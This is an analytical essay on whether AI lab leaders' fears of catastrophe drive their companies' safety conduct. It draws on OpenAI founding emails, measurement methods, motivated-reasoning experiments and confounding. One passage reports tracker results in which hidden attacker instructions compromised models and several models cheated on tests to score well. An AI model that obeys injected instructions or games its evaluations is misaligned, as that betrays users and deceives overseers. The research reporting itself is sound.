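Altman expressed concern about AI in private before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" of the new lab. In November he suggested bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

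These could be the plans of a man who took the danger seriously, but they could also be a good pitch to Musk, who had publicly warned about AI seven months before the first email and was an obvious person to fund the lab.

The founders also feared that the wrong people would control AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Musk's testimony that Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and that "There was no counterbalance." In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In September 2017 Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They feared that Musk might become the dictator. Altman told the jury that Musk had wanted complete control of a proposed for-profit arm, and had mentioned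 passing it to his children when his co-founders asked what would happen after he died.

Anyone measuring leaders' beliefs has to distinguish the fear that a rival will win from the fear that AI itself will cause a catastrophe. A leader who thinks the technology may kill everyone has a reason to slow down, but one who mainly fears a rival's victory has a reason to speed up. Musk's emails express plenty of concern, but much of it is about a rival winning.

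The documents also show that the founders were thinking about money. In September 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). He could have wanted that and still cared about safety. The letter that he and Sutskever sent the same month is more revealing because it describes, with unusual frankness for executives, how a financial interest affected their judgment. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had not pushed on the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough.

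But the record has serious gaps. Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, and OpenAI published its own selection of the emails while it was defending itself. Most of the useful documents date from 2015 to 2018 and concern two of the nine companies' leaders. Zuckerberg and Musk texted about possibly buying OpenAI together, but we can learn little from those texts about Zuckerberg's views on risk.

Testimony given in 2026 about feelings in 2017 is even weaker evidence. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over concerns about his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. He told the court that he believed he was trustworthy. Altman's and Musk's emails from the time are better evidence of what they felt than their later recollections.

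### Turning quotations into numbers

A researcher should begin by compiling a file of dated quotations, using the same search for every leader. Limiting the number of quotations per person per year keeps Musk, who talks about AI very often, from being overrepresented. Each entry should record the whole passage, the audience, the speaker's job at the time and the type of evidence.

Each statement should be dated to the day the person spoke, but published collections sometimes give the wrong date. The Future of Life Institute dates Hassabis's comparison of AI risk with climate change to 2024, but its link leads to a Guardian article from October 2023. It also dates Pichai's remark about missing out to 2024, but he made it in Paris in 2025. Errors like these can make a statement seem to come before a change in the company's position when it came after, or the reverse.

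Coders, the people who turn each quotation into a number, then need a separate scale for each of the two parts of concern.

| Code | Fear of catastrophe | Acceptance of human replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rejects the possibility | Says humans must keep control or that replacement would be a disaster |
| 1 | Calls it remote or theoretical | Calls it a loss with some consolations |
| 2 | Calls it possible but doesn't call for action | Says he has no preference |
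| 3 | Calls it serious and calls for action | Calls it acceptable |
| 4 | Calls it likely or puts it at 10 percent or more | Calls it good |
| Blank | Expresses no view | Expresses no view or only makes a forecast |

On the first scale, Amodei's estimate of 25 percent scores a 4 and Zuckerberg's "longer-term theoretical risks" scores a 1. Liang has been silent, so his score should be left blank rather than set to zero, which would record him as unworried.

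Two people should code every quotation separately, in random order, with the names of people and companies removed. Neither should know the labs' safety scores, especially since the index's reviewers graded some of the same quotations. It is better to hire coders who don't follow AI news, because those who do will recognize Musk even with his name removed.

The researcher then reports how far the coders agreed beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

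kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the coders sort 100 quotations into "worried" and "not worried". One calls 70 worried, the other calls 80 worried, and they agree on 86. Choosing at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent. Kappa, which discounts this chance agreement, is (0.86 − 0.62) ÷ 0.38, or 0.63. Klaus Krippendorff, who developed a similar measure, recommended requiring at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. For the five-point scales, a weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as smaller than one between 0 and 4.

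If agreement is low, the coders should discuss the disputed cases, rewrite the definitions and code a fresh batch. They would probably disagree about whether to give a 1, a 2 or a blank to Altman's 2025 prediction that living through the arrival of superintelligence will feel "impressive but manageable".

### Hardly anything on replacement

Most of the second column would be blank. The closest thing to a view in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 collection is Musk's forecast that AI will be in charge, which the institute took from the aggregator site News-Pravda rather than a recording. Zuckerberg's 2016 statement that machines would always be subservient unless people really messed something up is also a forecast rather than a view. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, Altman called a merger of humans and machines probably our best-case scenario, but coders could disagree about whether that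 means replacement or survival.

Musk says Page called him a "speciesist" for favoring humans over digital forms of life. If the story is accurate, Page would score near the top of the scale. But Musk tells it to explain why he founded a rival to Google, and Page no longer runs Google.

The clear statements that Amodei, Wang and OpenAI made in November 2026 all score zero, so the scale can't distinguish between their companies. The leaders may still disagree in private, since a leader who would welcome AI successors has good reason to keep quiet about it in front of employees, customers and legislators. For now, nobody can use these nine companies to test whether a leader's attitude to human replacement affects safety conduct.

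### Four ways a position can produce a belief

Leaders' fear of catastrophe is easier to study, but even if it is measured accurately, that fear may reflect the company's position. This can happen in four ways, and each leaves a different trace in the dated record.

| Route | Does anyone change his mind? | What the record looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic speech | No | Public statements change with the company's needs, and private ones don't |
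| Motivated reasoning | Yes | Public and private statements change together around the time of the new position |
| Appointment of people whose views fit | No | The new leader held the view for years, and the company's line changes when he arrives |
| Departure of people whose views don't fit | No | Those who stay keep their views, but the average changes |

Private documents are the best way to distinguish strategic speech from motivated reasoning, in which people come to sincerely believe conclusions that suit them. Without those documents, the two can look identical.

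The effect of appointment is easy to miss because a leader's belief can predate the company's conduct without causing it. Suppose investors want faster releases and install a chief executive who has dismissed AI risk since 2015. His belief came before his job, but the investors' wishes explain both his appointment and the faster releases. The company might have behaved much the same under anyone they would have accepted. This is less of a problem with founders, although people too frightened of AI to found a lab are missing from the comparison.

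Departures can change the average belief among a company's leaders even if no one changes their mind. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. If they were more worried than the people who stayed, their departure made OpenAI's leadership less worried on average.

A belief that comes from a leader's position can still affect the company's conduct. If commercial success made a leader calmer about risk, and he cut testing because he was calmer, then his belief changed what the company did. A researcher who finds that the position came first has learned where the belief came from, but hasn't shown that it made no difference.

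### Experiments on convenient beliefs

Motivated reasoning is hard to study in executives because nobody assigns them to companies at random, but debating tournaments do randomly assign people to sides. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. After learning the motion and their assigned side, the debaters prepared for 15 minutes and filled in one survey before the hour-long debate and another after it.

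One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The survey asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. A figure above 35 percent would help the side proposing the motion. Accurate answers improved the debaters' chances of winning a cash prize, so they had a reason to answer truthfully.

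Before the debate, the two sides already differed by 7.2 percentage points in how likely they thought such convenient facts were, and by 5.9 points in how likely they thought the proposing side was to win most of the debates in other rooms. They did not clearly differ at this stage in how they divided money between charities.

Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly shrink these gaps, which afterward were 5.1 points for the facts and 7.9 for the other debates. At the two online tournaments, debaters also answered factual questions on the second day, and the gap was still about 80 percent as large as it had been after the debate. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect either.

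Experience helped only in part. Debaters with more than the median number of years in debating had a gap of about 4 points on the facts, compared with 10 for the others, but they were just as biased about the strength of their side's case. Debaters have this bias even though people in debating know about it. The tournament judges expected a larger bias than the researchers found.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave 94 people the file from a lawsuit over a road accident. Each person played the plaintiff or the defendant and negotiated a settlement with an opponent. They also guessed what a judge would award and said what they thought was fair. Some learned their role before reading the file and others only afterward.

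In figures that Schwardmann and colleagues collected, learning the role before reading the file widened the gap between opponents' estimates by about $26,000 for the fair settlement and $25,500 for the judge's award. In their 1997 review of this research, Babcock and Loewenstein reported that 28 percent of the pairs who knew their roles first failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. Both groups read the same file, so the difference came from reading it with a side to defend.

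A later replication found effects about half as large. The debating effects were also only about a fifth as large as the average effect in earlier laboratory work. Researchers may have chosen topics on which people were especially easy to sway, or journals may have been more likely to publish striking results. The bias still looks real, but the first estimates of its size seem too high.

### Do the experiments apply to executives?

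Some of the research is more relevant to business. In one experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues summarize, advisers who could earn a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. They also cite a study in which managers misremembered past performance feedback in ways that kept them overconfident. In another study, squatters who received legal title to their land through something close to a lottery became more favorable to free markets. That study is especially relevant because the title was permanent and valuable, as a founder's shares can be.

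An executive argues for his company for years, so self-persuasion should have more time to work than it did in the debaters' 15 minutes of preparation. But the debaters were about 21 years old on average, and some of the facts they judged were obscure statistics that most of them had probably never thought about. Amodei and Hassabis have thought about AI risk for much of their careers, so a new incentive may change their beliefs less.

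A difference of 7 points is also small compared with the differences among lab leaders. An effect of that size might raise an estimate from 18 to 25 percent, but it couldn't explain the gap between Mensch, who dismisses extreme risk, and Amodei, who fears it. Years of repetition might have a much larger effect, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

Before applying the experiments, a researcher also has to decide which belief would suit each leader's position. Low fear was convenient for Meta, which released powerful models for anyone to download. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, so it benefits if people think the danger is real but manageable by a company like Anthropic. Motivated reasoning could therefore explain a calm Zuckerberg and a worried Amodei equally well. The researcher should write down which belief the theory predicts for each leader before looking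 at the quotations, because otherwise the theory could be made to fit whatever they said.

### Five leaders before and after

If a leader's belief came first, he should have expressed fear of AI before he had a lab to promote, and kept expressing it when his interests changed. If his position came first, he should have said nothing or held a different view until his interests changed, then moved toward the view that suited them. Nearly everyone in the industry talked more about AI risk in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, so a shift in what one leader said that year is evidence about the effect of his position only if it differs from the shift among other leaders.

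The table combines quotations collected by the Future of Life Institute with other dated public statements.

| Leader | Earlier record | Changes of position | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Co-founded OpenAI in December 2015; chief executive since 2019 | 2023: the bad case is "lights out for all of us". 2025: "impressive but manageable" |
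| Amodei | 2016: lead author of a paper on preventing AI accidents, while at Google | Joined OpenAI in 2016; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | 2023: warned senators that AI could help make bioweapons within two to three years. 2024: long essay on AI's benefits. 2025: 25 percent chance of catastrophe |
| Hassabis | No dated statement from before 2010 | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010; sold it to Google in 2014; took charge of the merged Google DeepMind in 2023 | 2023: signed the extinction statement and compared AI risk with climate change. 2025: called deception by AI "incredibly dangerous" |
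| Musk | 2014: AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" | Co-founded OpenAI in 2015; left its board in 2018; founded xAI in 2023 | 2023: some chance that AI kills everyone. 2024: 10 to 20 percent chance that it "goes bad". 2026: it "could kill us all" |
| Zuckerberg | No dated statement from before 2013 | Opened Facebook's AI lab in 2013 and a superintelligence lab in 2025 | 2016: fears are "hysterical". 2024: "longer-term theoretical risks". 2025: superintelligence will raise new safety concerns |

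Musk's timeline is the clearest case of belief coming first. He has sounded alarmed about AI as an outsider, as OpenAI's main donor, as an outsider again and as the owner of a competitor. He also funded safety research early, giving the Future of Life Institute $10 million for it in January 2015.

His interests seem to have influenced what he wanted done about the danger. In March 2023, after incorporating xAI earlier that month, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Although his fear came first, his company received an F in the 2026 safety index, which suggests that even an early, sincere and lasting belief does not guarantee a careful lab.

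Altman published his February 2015 warning three months before he proposed the lab to Musk, so his fear probably came first. His better-known remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world is weaker evidence because he made it in June 2015, when he was already planning the lab.

In the later years, position seems more likely to have come first. In 2023 Altman asked senators to require licenses. Two years later, when OpenAI had a huge business to protect, he told them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. His tone about extinction softened over the same period.

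He may have had an honest reason, because ChatGPT turned out to be far more obedient than the AI that people worried about in 2015. A more detailed timeline could help show whether his tone changed after new findings about the models or after new investments. OpenAI's official position softened less. In November 2025 the company still called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic, although a company post is the weakest type of evidence in the ranking.

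Amodei's interest in safety also came before his company. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), he and his co-authors proposed research on preventing accidents in AI systems. They deliberately avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence, so the paper doesn't establish that he already feared a catastrophe. His explicit warnings in the table all date from after he founded Anthropic, when they also suited the company's image. In 2024 he wrote an essay on AI's benefits, partly to answer his reputation for gloom. That change of emphasis would be convenient for a growing company, but he still gave his 25 percent estimate the following year. His timeline looks like belief coming first for his general interest in safety, but it provides little evidence about whether his level of fear also came first.

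Hassabis is harder to judge because he founded DeepMind before anyone recorded his views on AI risk. His co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, so the two had probably discussed it early. According to press reports at the time, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. They put more at risk by doing that than by giving an interview, so it is stronger evidence of concern. Hassabis also kept warning about AI after 2023, while Google was racing to catch up with OpenAI and Pichai was talking about the risk of missing out. He doesn't seem to have gone quiet because of his position, which somewhat supports the view that his beliefs came first.

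Zuckerberg's timeline fits both explanations. He already controlled a large AI lab when he first commented, and his comments always suited the lab, but he would have said the same things if he had never been worried.

In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz reports that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. This suggests a strategic motive but doesn't show what Zuckerberg himself believed. In 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He had already made superintelligence the company's goal, so his remarks changed after the goal did, though taking the technology more seriously could have caused both changes.

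### Were the early warnings a sales pitch?

A statement made before a lab's launch may still be insincere. Founders need staff and money before they open, and a frightening message might attract both. The debaters began to believe in their side while still preparing, so even a sincere belief could grow out of a plan to start a company.

OpenAI's emails support part of this objection. In November 2015 Brockman wrote that the launch message should above all appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. In December Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. In January 2016 Sutskever told the others that they could become less open as AI advanced, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." Altman had also planned to hold back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way.

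A mission that persuaded even a few leading researchers to join could save OpenAI a lot of money. In February 2016 Brockman noted that one leading Google researcher was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. OpenAI's standard offer to new hires was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. A researcher on the Google pay who accepted OpenAI's offer would have given up $465,000 a year.

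In these emails, the founders adjust their openness, wording and timing to suit recruitment. Nobody in them privately dismisses the danger, though we would expect that if the harshest version of the objection were right. A strategic motive is also hard to find in Musk's case, at least at the start, because he had no AI lab to staff in 2014. He later gave OpenAI about $38 million. Some of that money may have been meant to buy influence over the technology, as the 2017 fight over control suggests, but the size of the donation is still evidence that he believed the danger was real.

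If warnings were good for business, more technology executives would issue them. But Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI, and Zuckerberg has mostly played down the risk. This argument is stronger for large companies than for start-ups, because start-ups have a greater need for a cause that persuades people to accept lower pay.

A more direct check is whether a leader gives the same warning to audiences that want different things. Musk gave his estimate of 10 to 20 percent at a Saudi investment summit in October 2024, while xAI was raising money. If he had exaggerated the danger only to recruit safety-minded researchers, he would have had little reason to repeat the estimate there. However, some investors may like to hear that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous.

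## Accounting for other causes of safety conduct

Even if Amodei feared AI long before he had a company to promote, his fear might not be why Anthropic is careful. Anthropic also sells to businesses that want reliable products, and California can fine it under state law for breaking its own safety framework. Causes like these are hard to separate from a leader's beliefs, partly because a worried leader may have created some of them.

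### Seven rival causes

Each of these seven causes could be a confounder.

| Cause | Possible effect on the leader's belief | Possible effect on the lab's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive position | A leader who is behind would like to think the danger is exaggerated | A lab that is behind has less time to test |
| Customers and revenue | Banks and hospitals keep asking the leader about risk | The same customers won't buy a model that leaks their data |
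| Company size | The head of a giant company has many other risks to worry about | A giant company can afford testers, lawyers and security staff |
| Ownership and legal form | Investors prefer leaders who expect growth | A board with a public mission may block a launch |
| National law | Officials' warnings affect what leaders take seriously | The law requires certain tests and reports |
| Model capability | Watching a model break into a computer can frighten a leader | Only very capable models need the strictest safeguards |
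| Staff | Worried colleagues may persuade the leader | Worried engineers may run extra tests whatever the leader thinks |

A lab with more capable models can look more careful even if its leader isn't especially concerned about safety. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. A lab with the same rule wouldn't have to apply it if its models were too weak to reach that level.

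The influence of the law is easier to see, because some labs now have separate documents for legal compliance. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework uses similar figures, while its voluntary policy applies the term only to far worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, which can go beyond the law.

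The law probably explains a precaution that appears only in the compliance document, but one that appears only in the voluntary document needs another explanation, which may be the leader's belief.

### The nine companies side by side

The next table compares leaders' beliefs with the other possible causes of safety conduct. "Worried" means the leader has warned of catastrophe or signed a statement that does. We count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as being at the front because the institute's reviewers named them as the companies racing hardest toward the frontier. Being at the front covers both competitive position and capability. The other entries are simplified.

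| Company | Leader worried? | Place in the race | Main source of money | Size and ownership | Home law | Model weights | Early staff came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Front | Businesses | Specialist; public benefit corporation | US | Closed | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Yes | Front | Subscribers, businesses | Specialist; public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | US | Mostly closed | Google, universities, start-ups |
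| Google DeepMind | Yes (Hassabis) | Front | Google's advertisers | Part of a listed giant | US, UK | Mostly closed | University College London, Google |
| Meta | No | Front | Advertisers | Listed giant; Zuckerberg controls the votes | US | Mixed | Universities |
| Z.ai | Yes | Behind | Businesses | Listed specialist | China | Open | Tsinghua University |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unknown | Behind | Cloud customers | Part of a listed giant | China | Mostly open | Unknown |
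| xAI | Yes | Behind | Subscribers, Musk's other businesses | Part of Musk's SpaceX | US | Mostly closed | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Behind | At first, Liang's hedge fund | Private specialist | China | Open | Chinese universities |
| Mistral | No | Behind | Businesses, governments | Private specialist | EU | Mostly open | Google DeepMind, Meta |

Among the seven leaders with known views, belief correlates most closely with whether the company releases its model weights. Four of the five worried leaders, all but Zhang, mostly keep their weights private. The other two, Zuckerberg and Mensch, publish at least some of theirs. If a researcher found that worried leaders make safer models, the reason might only be that closed models are safer.

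Some recent tests suggest that closed models are often safer than open ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. Hidden instructions from attackers compromised an open model from Nvidia 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Open models from Z.ai and Nvidia were also among the worst on a test of whether models cheat to get a good score.

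Release type can't be the whole explanation, because two closed models also cheated a lot. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Hassabis oversaw both the model that did best on one test and a model that did very badly on the other, so his level of worry can't explain the difference.

A company's position in the race has little relation to its leader's beliefs, since three of the four leaders at the front are worried, as are two of the three others whose views are known. But position in the race closely matches rank on the safety index, where the four companies at the front hold the top four places. The companies with worried leaders are more spread out, ranking first, second, third, fifth and seventh.

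That match is weaker evidence because the index's own reviewers decided which companies were at the front. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments provides a separate check. Its six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored this high even though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, is not worried about AI risk. Large companies have more people to write public documents, so disclosure bias may explain part of this pattern.

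Legal form is a weaker rival to belief as an explanation of safety conduct because it may itself depend on leaders' beliefs. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit, but their leaders helped choose that form. Musk also set up xAI as a public benefit corporation and had dropped the status by 2024, so the form lasts only if the people in control want it to.

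### Four weakened pledges

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) listed eight of the twelve companies with published policies as having stated conditions for halting development, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that all four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

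OpenAI added an escape clause in April 2025. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic replaced its pledge in February 2026. The reviewers found that Meta had backed away from its policy's statement that "we will stop development" if it couldn't mitigate a critical risk. They thought Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment.

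Companies whose leaders' beliefs differ as much as Amodei's and Zuckerberg's moved in the same direction, which points to a shared pressure. Competition is the obvious candidate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one Anthropic executive argued against the company making promises on its own "if competitors are blazing ahead". Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the company also found its old policy out of step with the anti-regulatory mood in Washington.

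Even when competition weakens safety conduct at every lab, leaders' beliefs could still explain differences between labs. Suppose a worried leader's lab scores 80 for its safety conduct and an unworried leader's lab scores 50, and competition then lowers both scores by 20 points, to 60 and 30. Competition explains the whole decline, but belief could still explain the 30-point gap both before and after it. If the worried leader's lab had fallen only to 70, belief might also have reduced the effect of competition there.

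The four companies changed their policies over about a year, so each one that weakened its pledge may have made it easier for the next to do so, even if competition was no fiercer than before. To tell whether the companies were imitating one another or responding to a common pressure, a researcher would need internal drafts that showed when each began to reconsider its pledge.

Competition may also affect safety conduct by changing leaders' beliefs. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the world could become less safe. A leader who accepts that argument may fear AI as much as before and still decide to continue, because he has become more pessimistic about his rivals. Measuring how much he fears AI would not detect this change in his beliefs.

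The labs also moved together on subjects other than pauses. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. In September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). These were only statements, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down.

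The September agreement also shows how a comparison between labs can miss a leader's influence. It came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers, and just after Amodei published his plan for slowing down. If that plan helped persuade the other leaders, his beliefs affected several companies at once. The differences in safety conduct between labs might then stay the same, and a researcher who looked only at those differences would conclude that Amodei's beliefs had no effect.

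### What to hold constant

Controlling for a confounder improves the estimate, while controlling for a mediator, such as a safety team, hides part of the effect.

Here is an invented example. Half of all labs are rich and half are poor. Worried leaders run three quarters of the rich labs and one quarter of the poor ones. Every lab starts with a conduct score of 30. Being rich adds 20 points and having a safety team adds 20. A worried leader adds 5 directly, perhaps because he reads the test results himself. Worried leaders build a safety team 80 percent of the time and unworried leaders 20 percent of the time, so the full effect of worry is:

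5 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 17 points

| Labs compared | Average score, worried leaders | Average score, unworried leaders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs | 66 | 39 | 27 |
| Rich labs | 71 | 54 | 17 |
| Poor labs | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| Rich labs with a safety team | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Poor labs with a safety team | 55 | 50 | 5 |

Comparing all labs overstates the effect of leaders' worry, because worried leaders tend to run richer labs. Comparing labs of equal wealth gives the right answer. Holding the safety team constant as well leaves only the 5 points that worry adds directly, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that leaders' beliefs hardly matter.

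Controlling for a mediator can also create a new bias, as *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) points out. An unworried leader who has a safety team probably has it for some other reason, such as a demanding customer, who may also improve the lab's conduct in other ways. Among labs with safety teams, unworried leaders would then get credit for conduct that had other causes, and the gap between them and worried leaders could shrink below 5 points or even reverse.

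The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises researchers, as a general rule, not to control for anything that comes after the supposed cause. *Regression and Causality* (2020) describes an exception. Suppose an accident frightens a leader and, a year later, makes customers demand more tests. The leader's fear came first but didn't cause the customers' demand. The researcher should hold that demand constant, because otherwise its effect on testing would look like an effect of the leader's fear.

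Revenue is harder to deal with because it can be both a confounder and a mediator. It pays for tests and may affect what a leader believes, but a leader's reputation for caution can also increase it by attracting customers. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) examines this kind of problem in studies that compare groups before and after a change. It is hard to justify either controlling for a variable that the change affects or ignoring it.

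One partial solution is to control for conditions as they were before the leader could have influenced them. For someone who takes over an existing lab, the researcher can control for its revenue, staff and legal form on the day the leader arrived. This doesn't work for founders, since the company had no revenue or staff before they started it. At Anthropic, a researcher could reasonably control for American law, the state of the market in 2021 and the money available to AI start-ups that year. The company's legal form, its safety teams and its decision to keep its weights private came later, and Amodei's beliefs may have influenced all of them.

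At Mistral, Mensch's doubts about extreme risk may have made him more willing to publish model weights, or he may have published them to compete with richer American companies. Controlling for open release would hide some of the effect of his doubts if they came first, but not controlling for it would exaggerate their effect if the business plan came first. A careful researcher would report the result with and without that control.

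### The people who never founded a lab

Suppose 100 people have the talent and money to found a frontier lab, and that half of them are concerned about catastrophe.

| | Concerned | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|
| Had the chance to found a lab | 50 | 50 |
| Founded one | 10 | 30 |
| Did not | 40 | 20 |

A study of the 40 resulting labs would miss the 40 concerned people who stayed out. Some of them would have stayed out anyway, as 20 of the unconcerned people did. If the two groups are otherwise alike, concern kept about 20 of the 40 from founding a lab. The study would leave out those 20, although concern affected them more than it affected any of the founders.

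Counting the people who stayed out of founding labs can greatly change the estimated effect of concern. Suppose 10 of 50 concerned people and 30 of 50 unconcerned people each found a lab, and that each lab creates one unit of risk if its founder is concerned and two if not. A comparison of labs would show that concern halves the risk. But the concerned group created 10 units in total, while the unconcerned group created 60, six times as much. The difference would be smaller if other people founded labs in place of those who stayed out, and many founders have said that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

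The concerned people who do found labs are also unusual. They may be especially ambitious, for example, because it takes a strong motive to build something you fear. Suppose half of each group is very ambitious, but all 10 concerned founders are, compared with 20 of the 30 unconcerned founders. If ambitious people rush their releases, the concerned founders' labs will look less careful than they would if concern were the only difference. *Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) explains more generally that when data cover only part of a population, the researcher has in effect controlled for whatever determines who is included.

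The best remedy is to start with people instead of labs. A researcher could list the senior AI researchers and technology investors of 2015, record what each had said about the danger by then, and follow them to see who founded a lab, who joined one and who refused. This would cover far more than nine people, but it would still miss anyone whose fears had kept them out of AI before 2015.

Selection continues after a lab opens, as investors replace leaders whose views don't suit them and worried employees leave.

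### The case for structure

The structural explanation is that a lab's competitive position, owners and legal duties determine most of its safety conduct, so almost any chief executive would act in much the same way. The four weakened pledges are good evidence for this, because the leaders who weakened them had very different views. The reversed bans on military use are also good evidence. Being among the leading developers also predicts a high place in the index better than having a leader who is worried about AI does. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, but his company's framework doesn't define who decides whether to deploy a model.

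Formal rules can also limit what a leader may do. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model, the chief executive needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission.

A change of leader would be a useful test. If a leader unworried about AI risk replaced a worried one, the market and the law stayed the same, and the lab's conduct barely changed over the next few years, structural causes such as the market and the law would explain that conduct better than leaders' beliefs. The structural explanation would also gain support if labs under very different leaders adopted the same precautions when a law required them and none went further.

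### The case for individual leaders

Leaders also have a lot of freedom within those limits. Anthropic's chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta's chief AI officer has to approve each deployment. Founders created much of the company structure that might seem to be a separate cause of safety conduct, including the legal form and first safety teams. Treating that structure as independent of the founders' beliefs would underestimate the beliefs' effect.

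Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that labs can respond differently to the same customer. In February 2026, the defense secretary gave Amodei a deadline to roll back the company's safeguards or risk losing a $200 million contract and being effectively blacklisted, Duffy and Eadicicco reported. Anthropic would not accept AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and it gave up the contract. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints". However, Anthropic's objections concerned unreliable weapons and gaps in surveillance law, and Musk has also warned of human extinction. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for the influence of leaders' values than for the influence of their fear of catastrophe.

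The case that leaders' beliefs cause safety conduct would be stronger if similar labs received the same demand and each responded in line with what its leaders had said years earlier. It would also be stronger if a lab kept an expensive precaution that its rivals had dropped and that no law or customer required.

A lab with a long lead over its rivals would be especially informative, because competition would give its leader less reason to hurry. If worried leaders with such a lead slowed down and unworried ones didn't, belief would be the natural explanation. If none of them slowed down, it would be hard to argue that fear of catastrophe was restraining any of them.

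## Drawing conclusions from nine companies

Until some lab has that kind of lead, researchers have to work with the nine companies in the index. The three chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk run the three highest-ranked companies. That match could be due to chance, and with so few companies the odds are easy to calculate.

### How often luck would produce the match

The first step is to check who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories include Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, as well as xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Musk. The Future of Life Institute's company-by-company list of signatories includes nobody from Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

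A missing name is harder to interpret than a signature. Liang founded DeepSeek in July 2023, two months after the statement came out, so perhaps nobody asked him to sign.

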